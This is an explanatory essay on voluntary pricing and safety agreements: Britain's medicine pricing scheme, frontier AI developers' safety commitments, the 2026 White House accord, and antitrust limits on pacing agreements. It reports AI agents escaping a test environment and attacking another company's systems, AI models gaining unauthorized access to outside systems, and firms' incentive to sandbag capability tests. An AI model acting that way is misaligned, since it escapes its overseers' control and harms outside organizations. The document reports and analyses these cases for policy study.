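Britain has had voluntary agreements on drug prices since 1957. Unlike the American proposal, these agreements include the government, both as the main buyer and as a regulator that can impose terms on companies that refuse. The current agreement, the Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing, Access and Growth, runs from 2024 to the end of 2028. Its parties are the health department, the National Health Service in England and the drug companies' trade association.

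The scheme limits how fast the health service's total bill for branded medicines can grow. If sales exceed the limit, companies pay back the difference. For example, if the limit were £10 billion and sales reached £11.5 billion (invented figures), companies would have to return £1.5 billion, or about 13% of their sales. The actual calculation treats newer and older medicines differently, and companies pay a higher rate on older medicines whose prices have not fallen much.

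This is a substantial cost term, and companies have kept to agreements of this kind for decades. A company that leaves falls under a separate scheme with payments fixed by law, so it can't free-ride by selling to the health service on its own terms. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because the health service has its own records of what it buys.

The companies still disagree with the government, and have reason to disagree with one another. All of them pay the same percentage on newer medicines, so a company whose sales are flat has to help pay for its rivals' growth. In 2023 the rate under the previous agreement reached 26.5%, and two large companies, AbbVie and Eli Lilly, left the agreement. Under the current scheme, the rate for newer medicines rose from 15.1% in 2024 to 22.9% in 2025. That summer the government and the industry tried and failed to renegotiate the terms.

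In December 2025, under a trade arrangement with the United States, Britain agreed to pay more for new medicines and to cap the repayment rate for newer medicines at 15% from 2026. The rate for 2026 is 14.5%. The scheme still includes a cost term, but its level now depends partly on an agreement between the two governments.

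## What frontier AI developers have agreed and what they have left out

Governments have been involved in most of the joint promises made by frontier AI developers. Since 2023 the leading companies have signed three sets of safety commitments with governments, a European code of practice, and an agreement among themselves to share information. None of these documents sets a price, a safety budget, an amount of computing power or a release date. Several of the same companies did accept a joint term on electricity costs in March 2026.

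### Commitments from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises at the White House. They promised to let insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for dangerous behavior (red-teaming), and to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model. They also promised to share information about risks, encourage outsiders to report flaws, mark AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could do. Finally, they promised to study AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

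The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then available. A company catching up with its rivals could therefore release a model as capable as theirs without red-teaming it and still keep its promise. Protecting model weights can be expensive, but the companies did not say how much they would spend on it.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the number of signatories later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

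This is an output term, but each company sets its own thresholds. One developer might promise to stop if its model could help a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, while another promises to stop only if its model could help someone with no training. If their models were equally capable, the first might have to stop while the second carried on, and both would have kept their promises.

Some companies have also made their restraint depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors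 were racing ahead.

The Frontier Model Forum is closer to an ordinary trade association, because only companies belong to it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

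- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to break into a model or tamper with it
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own

Sharing is voluntary and was at first limited to members. Company experts and lawyers spent about a year defining the agreement's scope and setting up legal protections. By February 2026, members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. They had also used the agreement to prepare test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers next.

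Of the three categories, capabilities of concern come closest to competitively sensitive information. If a developer warns the others that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack, they also learn something about how far ahead that developer is. None of the categories includes prices, costs or release plans.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, use outside evaluators. It also requires them to give safety staff appropriate money and computing power, but doesn't specify an amount. By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed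 only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the earlier commitments.

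The accord's main text is about a page long. It begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, and then describes four layers of controls and audits. On December 3, administration officials met the signatories and set dates for each layer, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

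| Layer | What each company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by December 31, 2026 |
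| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the staff and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers intend. The clause on hacking addressed recent incidents in which AI models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

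The accord's wording is cautious. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US government, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He found "will" only in their promise to meet regularly to write standards. He may have slightly understated the commitment, because the closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it.

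The December dates make the promises easier to check, but their order is odd. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee's review of the company's compliance is due the same day as those standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). No agency supervises compliance. The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that this lets companies define the scope of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

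The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the FTC could still act under existing law against companies that break their public promises. Specific promises would be easier to enforce, because it is fairly easy to prove that a company had no auditor on January 1 but hard to prove that its controls were not "robust".

### The promises sorted by kind

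The table covers the five safety agreements and the electricity pledge. It has no column for price terms because none of the six documents contains any.

| Agreement | Technical code | Information sharing | Audit and disclosure | Cost term | Output or pace term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Red-team models, protect weights, mark AI-made content | Share information on risks | Encourage outsiders to report flaws; publish reports on models | None; research promised without a budget | None |
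| Seoul, 2024 | Assess and reduce severe risks | Work toward sharing | Publish a framework; explain the role of outsiders | None; "sufficient resources" | Stop if risks exceed the company's own thresholds |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | None | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | None | None | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure models, respect copyright | Report serious incidents to authorities | Outside evaluation, with exceptions; reports to the EU's AI Office | None; appropriate resources | Proceed only if risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria |
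| Electricity pledge, March 2026 | Offer backup power in emergencies, where possible | None | None | Pay the full cost of data centers' power and grid upgrades | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to check them, joint work on standards | Regular meetings | Outside auditor; board committee | None | None |

Some entries could go in another column, because an outside audit costs money and a company that has to finish a risk assessment before releasing a model may release it later. But the companies never agreed on how much to spend or how long to wait.

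The Seoul commitments and the EU code come closest to limiting output, but both let each developer decide how much risk is too much. The accord's deadlines apply to hiring and procedures, so a developer could meet all of them while releasing a new model every week. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reported that the critic Gary Marcus had noted the accord doesn't mention pacing, even though some of its signatories were calling for it two weeks earlier.

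The US government also has a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, which could affect when companies release them. Its terms were not public in August 2026, and the White House would not say whether it planned to publish them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

### A joint promise to pay for electricity

Data centers need new power plants and transmission lines, and utilities often spread the cost of such projects across all their customers. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI promised to prevent this, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

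The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) commits companies to "paying the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, no matter what". They must build, bring or buy the new power they need, pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, and pay for power brought online for those data centers even if they don't use it. The pledge shows that forums can sometimes agree on a cost term.

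The pledge contains no method for calculating those costs or dividing them when others share the infrastructure. Suppose a data center needs a $100 million transmission line that will also serve a growing town (invented figures). The company might offer $60 million because the town will use 40% of the line, while the utility might ask for the whole amount. The pledge's wording seems to favor the utility. The White House announced no audits or penalties, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*.

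Companies still had good reasons to sign. Many communities were resisting new data centers, and a delay can cost a data center's owner more than a power line would. In a poll MercoPress reported that September, 65% of registered voters opposed having a data center built in their area. Microsoft and Anthropic had made similar promises on their own in January and February, respectively, so the joint pledge partly confirmed what companies were already offering.

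Local and state officials can also put pressure on a single company. Each company negotiates its own electricity rates, and state officials can hold up a project if they think the company's offer is too low, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can act against a single utility. Officials have less power over a developer that spends too little on model safety. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for their data centers than for the models the centers help create.

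By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed the pledge. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, said it was unclear whether consumers would save money. With so many signatories and no common measure, it would be hard to tell who had kept the pledge.

### Money and computing power for safety research

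Frontier developers have made one modest joint payment toward safety. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for independent research. Even if the four companies had provided $10 million by themselves, they would have paid an average of $2.5 million each. By comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that year that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

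The companies can agree on a small fund more easily than on a safety budget because they pay once, the research may help all of them, and a company that pays less than its rivals gains very little. The 22 utilities in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations share an annual budget about 11 times the size of the companies' initial fund, but they also get regular inspections in return.

OpenAI made a much larger promise on its own in July 2023. It said it would devote, over the following four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, Superalignment. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

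OpenAI's pledge was smaller than it sounded because the 20% applied only to computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that this was 100 units. OpenAI would then have promised the team 20 units over four years, an average of five a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, those five units would be 1% of that year's total. A promise to give safety research 20% of all future computing power would have grown with the company.

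OpenAI doesn't appear to have kept even the smaller promise. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Some also said the company had never clearly explained how to calculate the 20%.

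Antitrust law can't explain this failure, because a company doesn't need its rivals' permission to set its own research budget. It can't explain Anthropic's decision to drop its promise about training either. Computing power that goes to safety research can't also train or run products, so a company gives up more by keeping such a promise when competition intensifies. One company's experience doesn't show what would have happened if all the developers had promised 20%, but they would have needed a way to check one another's figures.

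### How well companies have kept their promises

In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into specific actions and looked for public evidence of each. OpenAI had the highest score, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

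A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not publish what it did. This is a particular problem for the security of model weights, which a company may have good reason to keep secret. The scores also don't measure the effect of the commitments. OpenAI might have red-teamed its models anyway, and there is no group of similar developers outside the agreement to compare with the signatories, as there was for the chemical industry.

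The Seoul commitments were more definite. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and 12 of the 20 had done so by December 2025. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, then assessed those 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%.

A company that had adopted, for each criterion, the best practice already present in any of the frameworks would have scored 52%. Companies were therefore failing to match measures that at least one competitor had found practical. They had agreed in Seoul to stop development in extreme cases, but most did not set a clear capability threshold for pausing, which was one of the most common gaps.

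These percentages measure how closely frameworks match the researchers' criteria, not how safe the models are. A company could ignore an excellent framework or be careful despite having a vague one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI policy, tried to include companies' conduct in the safety index it published in December 2025. Its expert reviewers graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people.

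The Seoul commitments were worded loosely enough to leave room for dispute over whether Google had broken them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model's first safety report several weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google had called the March version experimental and maintained that it was meeting them. The Seoul text had no rule on whether an experimental version counts as a release, and it gave no one the authority to decide.

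### Information about rivals that copy models

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by asking it many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Developers often use this method, called distillation, lawfully on their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

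Developers gain from warning one another about such copying, because someone blocked by one company may move to another. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun sharing information about it through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's update two months earlier did not mention copying, although its threats category covers attempts to gain unauthorized access to models.

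According to Bloomberg, the exchange remained limited because the companies were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share. Their doubts were reasonable, because a list of suspicious accounts, unlike a description of a jailbreak, identifies customers. If the three largest sellers compared lists and all cut off the same customer, it could sue them for organizing a boycott, especially if it also competed with them. Each company could reduce that risk by deciding for itself whom to block, but the customer might still argue that they had agreed in private.

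This is better evidence for the legal explanation than anything in the safety commitments, because the companies wanted to share the information and expected to benefit from it, yet held back. But the account came from unnamed people, and companies that want an antitrust exemption have a reason to describe the law as an obstacle. The law also only limited the exchange, whereas the developers do not appear to have reached any agreement at all on prices or safety budgets.

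### Are audits and board review already costly?

The documents mostly follow the general pattern. Developers have agreed on tests, reports and procedures, and have left budgets, thresholds and release dates to each company. A defender of the accord could argue that outside audits and board review are costly concessions, even though the text contains no figures.

An auditor must see information a developer would rather keep secret, and may report that a model is dangerous. If the model later causes harm, a court could use the report to decide whether the company had been reckless. The Cato Institute counts this as an advantage of the accord. A board committee that has been warned also finds it harder to claim ignorance. The National Law Review says the committee could matter most when a company has strong financial reasons to release a model despite unresolved risks.

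The audit fee is unlikely to be the main expense. Suppose an audit costs $5 million and a new model brings in $10 million a day (invented figures). A company that waits three weeks for the auditor's report loses or postpones $210 million in revenue, while one that releases the model during the audit pays only the fee.

The accord doesn't require a company to wait, and it doesn't let the auditor or the committee stop a release. Sanger wrote that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts in their development process, but the text only requires them to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator who carries out assessments, which could mean a single visit a year. A company can also choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, and Responsible Care showed that certification may change little when the code requires no particular result.

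The cost also differs between signatories. According to Nautilus, Altman had committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators before the accord, so an outside auditor may add little to OpenAI's expenses. A company with less experience of outside testing would have more to change. Board review may matter less at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who disagree with him. Because each company chooses its own auditor and standards, they could all sign without settling these differences.

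Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) argues that the market will enforce the accord because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits and lost customers. That threat is real after a visible accident, but before an accident customers would need to know which companies had done badly in their audits, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell them.

Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), and Elon Musk spoke of "grading each other's homework". The four layers don't provide for this, since every report goes to the company's own board. Nuclear utilities' chief executives, by contrast, learn one another's grades. The accord's regular meetings could lead to a similar system, but the developers would first have to agree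 to share their audit results with one another.

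## Could AI developers agree on pace, computing power or spending?

The developers' joint safety documents leave each company free to decide how fast to build more capable models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a pacing agreement, in which frontier developers would limit how fast they raise their models' capabilities.

### What Amodei proposed

Two developments convinced Amodei that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

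The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, at four levels that range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

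Anthropic promised to take the first step alone, but the second requires its rivals to take part. Amodei wrote in a footnote that some of that second step would require "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". He suggested that the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the design of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight gives an example of a checkpoint, in which a model that can break into software on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer went further.

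Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly said they also supported a slower pace in principle, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman promised to let evaluators in, but wrote on September 13 that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Two days later its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

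### From a voluntary agreement to a law

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for a law. The table draws on summaries in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Proposed legal duty | What Anthropic was doing on its own |
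|---|---|
| Assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release | Had begun to assess the risks of internal training and use |
| Undergo tests and audits by an agency or a licensed outsider, with officials able to block a dangerous model | Used outside testers, who had no legal power to block a model |
| Give independent evaluators employee-like access | Had begun working with embedded evaluators |
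| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | Planned to try a 14-day wait |
| Meet safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities | Delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January |

Anthropic said it would delay the training further if its security and alignment work wasn't ready by January. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others.

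The difference between the 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law gives a rough idea of how much restraint a company thinks it can exercise alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer takes 120 days to build each model and needs the previous model throughout. It would build about three models a year without a wait, 2.7 with a 14-day wait and 1.9 with a 75-day wait, the midpoint of Amodei's range. If the developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival and waits alone, the short wait uses up about a sixth of its lead and the long one about five-sixths. The example exaggerates the slowdown, because the developer could continue its research with older models while it waited.

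Leads of this size are realistic. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and called the six-week training delay "very substantial".

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for a series of capability thresholds. A developer could cross each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model's behavior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress a week earlier, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

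OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gives it 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is 1 divided by their geometric mean. Comparisons are fair only if the models are tested on the same text, divided into pieces in the same way. A company facing a limit would have a reason to make its model look worse, so someone else would have to run the test.

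OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers had similar standards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has slowed down on its own for a matter of weeks and wants assurance about its rivals before doing more.

### The argument that a pacing agreement is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The case against a pacing agreement, as Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, and Holland & Knight set it out, rests on five premises:

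1. The developers compete with one another.
2. They have agreed on a limit, and are not each deciding alone.
3. The limit reduces or delays what they produce.
4. Courts condemn such an agreement as illegal per se, unless it supports some wider and legitimate collaboration.
5. Even under the more lenient rule of reason, a court will not accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

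Nobody seriously disputes the first premise, but the second is already the subject of a lawsuit. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs have no internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's public reply as an acceptance, and they cite the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

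Public support for the same idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. The companies named no common limit and have since slowed down at different times and by different amounts, which looks more like separate decisions. But the suit shows that companies can face expensive litigation before they have signed anything.

The third premise is more open to argument, because a developer could slow its research and still sell as much of its current model as customers want. But buyers would have to wait longer for a better product. The US government's suit against the carmakers was about this kind of delay, and the European Commission has fined companies for restricting technical development even when they had not fixed a price.

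Developers could make three replies. The first is that safety is part of a product's quality. Customers can't easily tell whether a model will leak their data or damage their systems, so a common standard could help them choose and increase demand. This argument works well for a standard that customers can use, but less well for a general slowdown, since, as Felstead notes, most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who take no part in any transaction. The Supreme Court also rejected the engineers' claim that competitive bidding made buildings dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a limit that applied only after a model failed a test, given the scale of the possible harm.

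Another reply is that a legitimate joint project needs the limit. Suppose two developers write a secret set of questions to test whether models can help make a biological weapon. They would have to promise not to train their models on those questions, or the test would be useless. A promise not to start any new training until the joint research was finished would be much harder to justify, because the research could go ahead without it. The joint research statute doesn't cover limits on output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that Congress could amend it to allow temporary limits in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability.

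The developers could also reply that the government told them to slow down. This defense is strong if a statute requires the limit, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy, but much weaker if officials only encouraged it informally. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing program would not have made it lawful. A White House ceremony would therefore offer little protection to developers who agreed on a limit there.

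### Three possible agreements

How much these arguments matter depends on the terms. Consider three drafts, each of which restricts developers more than the one before.

Developers could agree on a shared test of their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with each company deciding for itself what to do about the results. The legal risk is low because no company gives up any freedom to compete. The main danger is that results for an unreleased model would reveal its capabilities to rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market, and Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason. Developers could reduce the risk of disclosure by sending results to an outside evaluator instead of to one another.

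Companies would probably keep such an agreement because it would place little burden on them. But it might not achieve much because, like the chemical companies' audits, it would require a procedure but not a particular result.

**A shared test that a model must pass before release** is an output term, since a model that fails can't go on sale. It also resembles an ordinary product safety standard, especially if any developer can pass by making its model safer. A court would want to know who set the pass mark and whether newcomers had a fair chance of meeting it.

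The penalty for failure also matters. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which one model's failure leads other developers to pause work on similar models. Suppose company A's model fails and needs 60 days of repairs, while company B's similar model passes. A simple pass mark would delay only A, but the coordinated scheme may also delay B, denying its customers a model that passed.

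Alaga and Schuett describe several ways AI developers could pause. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause carries the most legal risk. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this version easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

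A rule about release would also let a developer keep a model that failed the test and use it internally to build a better one. Amodei's principles cover training and internal use for this reason. Evaluators would need access to a company's internal systems to check compliance. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not yet given evaluators fully employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

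**A cap on training compute.** Suppose developers promise that, for the next two years, none of them will use more than 100 units of computing power to train a model. This is the legally riskiest draft because it applies to safe and dangerous models alike and limits the product's main input. It resembles the steel industry's Depression-era ban on new blast furnaces.

A cap could also save its members a lot of money. If three developers each plan to spend $10 billion on training but agree to spend only $6 billion each, every developer saves $4 billion and their ranking may stay the same (invented figures). The savings would give them a selfish reason to want the agreement, which a promise to spend more on safety would not. But a court would find the cap harder to distinguish from a cartel.

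Each developer would still gain by exceeding the cap in secret, or by getting around it lawfully. Under a cap of 100 units, a company that finds a way to train with half the computing power can build a model that would previously have required 200. Amodei conceded that companies might be able to game limits on inputs, according to The New Indian Express. A cap would also hurt a company with many chips and ordinary methods more than one with few chips and excellent researchers.

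| Draft | What each developer still decides | Legal risk in the US | How rivals could check | Main reason to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test | Whether and when to release | Low, if results stay with an outsider | Outside evaluator repeats the test | Avoiding embarrassment |
| Pass mark for release | How to make the model pass | Moderate to high, depending on its design | Releases are public; internal use is not | Revenue lost while waiting |
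| Compute cap | How to use a fixed amount of computing power | High | Evaluators inside data centers | A more capable model than rivals have |

The compute cap is the hardest to verify. In the 1963 test ban treaty, governments prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which they could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect. The New Indian Express argues that AI training is more like the underground tests, because a data center training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference at companies that let them in.

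Developers outside the agreement would also gain by continuing. Amodei put Chinese models at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones, so a long pause could erase the lead. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China to prevent this. The New Indian Express doubts that these controls would be enough, citing a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a lagging country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls.

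None of these drafts sets a minimum budget for safety, and neither do Amodei's five principles. A promise by each developer to use 20% of its computing power for safety would probably carry less legal risk than a compute cap, because it would not directly limit what anyone builds. But it would be difficult to enforce, as OpenAI's own failed promise suggests, because companies can argue about what counts as safety work. It might be easier for them to contribute to a shared pool of computing power for testing, which Felstead includes among the useful forms of collaboration. Each contribution would be easy to measure and necessary to the joint project.

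Anthropic has already taken on a large safety expense by itself. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. That is $200 million a year, almost twice the budget of the nuclear operators' institute.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

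FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He feared that regulation would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion, and said Trump would decide the government's policy.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more encouraging. He suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety, and offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. No company had asked for one when he spoke in mid-September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. This weakens the claim that the law was the main obstacle, although the essay was then only five days old.

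Two enforcers from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption, Mondaq reported. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said that companies can make their products safe without coordinating, and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

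These officials and the developers may partly be talking about different agreements. Existing law probably allows a shared test or an exchange of information about attacks. It is much less likely to allow a compute cap, and the officials did not say it would. Kanter and Ferguson may see that as a reason not to change the law.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One wanted regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Another warned that if safety could excuse a restriction on competition, companies would soon ask for the same treatment for other social goals. At least one was open to an exemption and wanted clear rules for any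 explicit coordination.

Other critics see pacing as a plan to protect the leading companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a small group of companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

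The concern about a cartel has some merit. A limit that applied equally to everyone could preserve the leader's position, and only large companies can easily afford extensive audits. Amodei's principles would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most small companies but not a newcomer that catches up. But Anthropic delayed its own training without any promise from its rivals, which a company that only wanted a cartel would not do. Meanwhile, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

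Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think pacing is too weak and have proposed a permanent ban on AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause or ban neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he thinks companies can build them safely.

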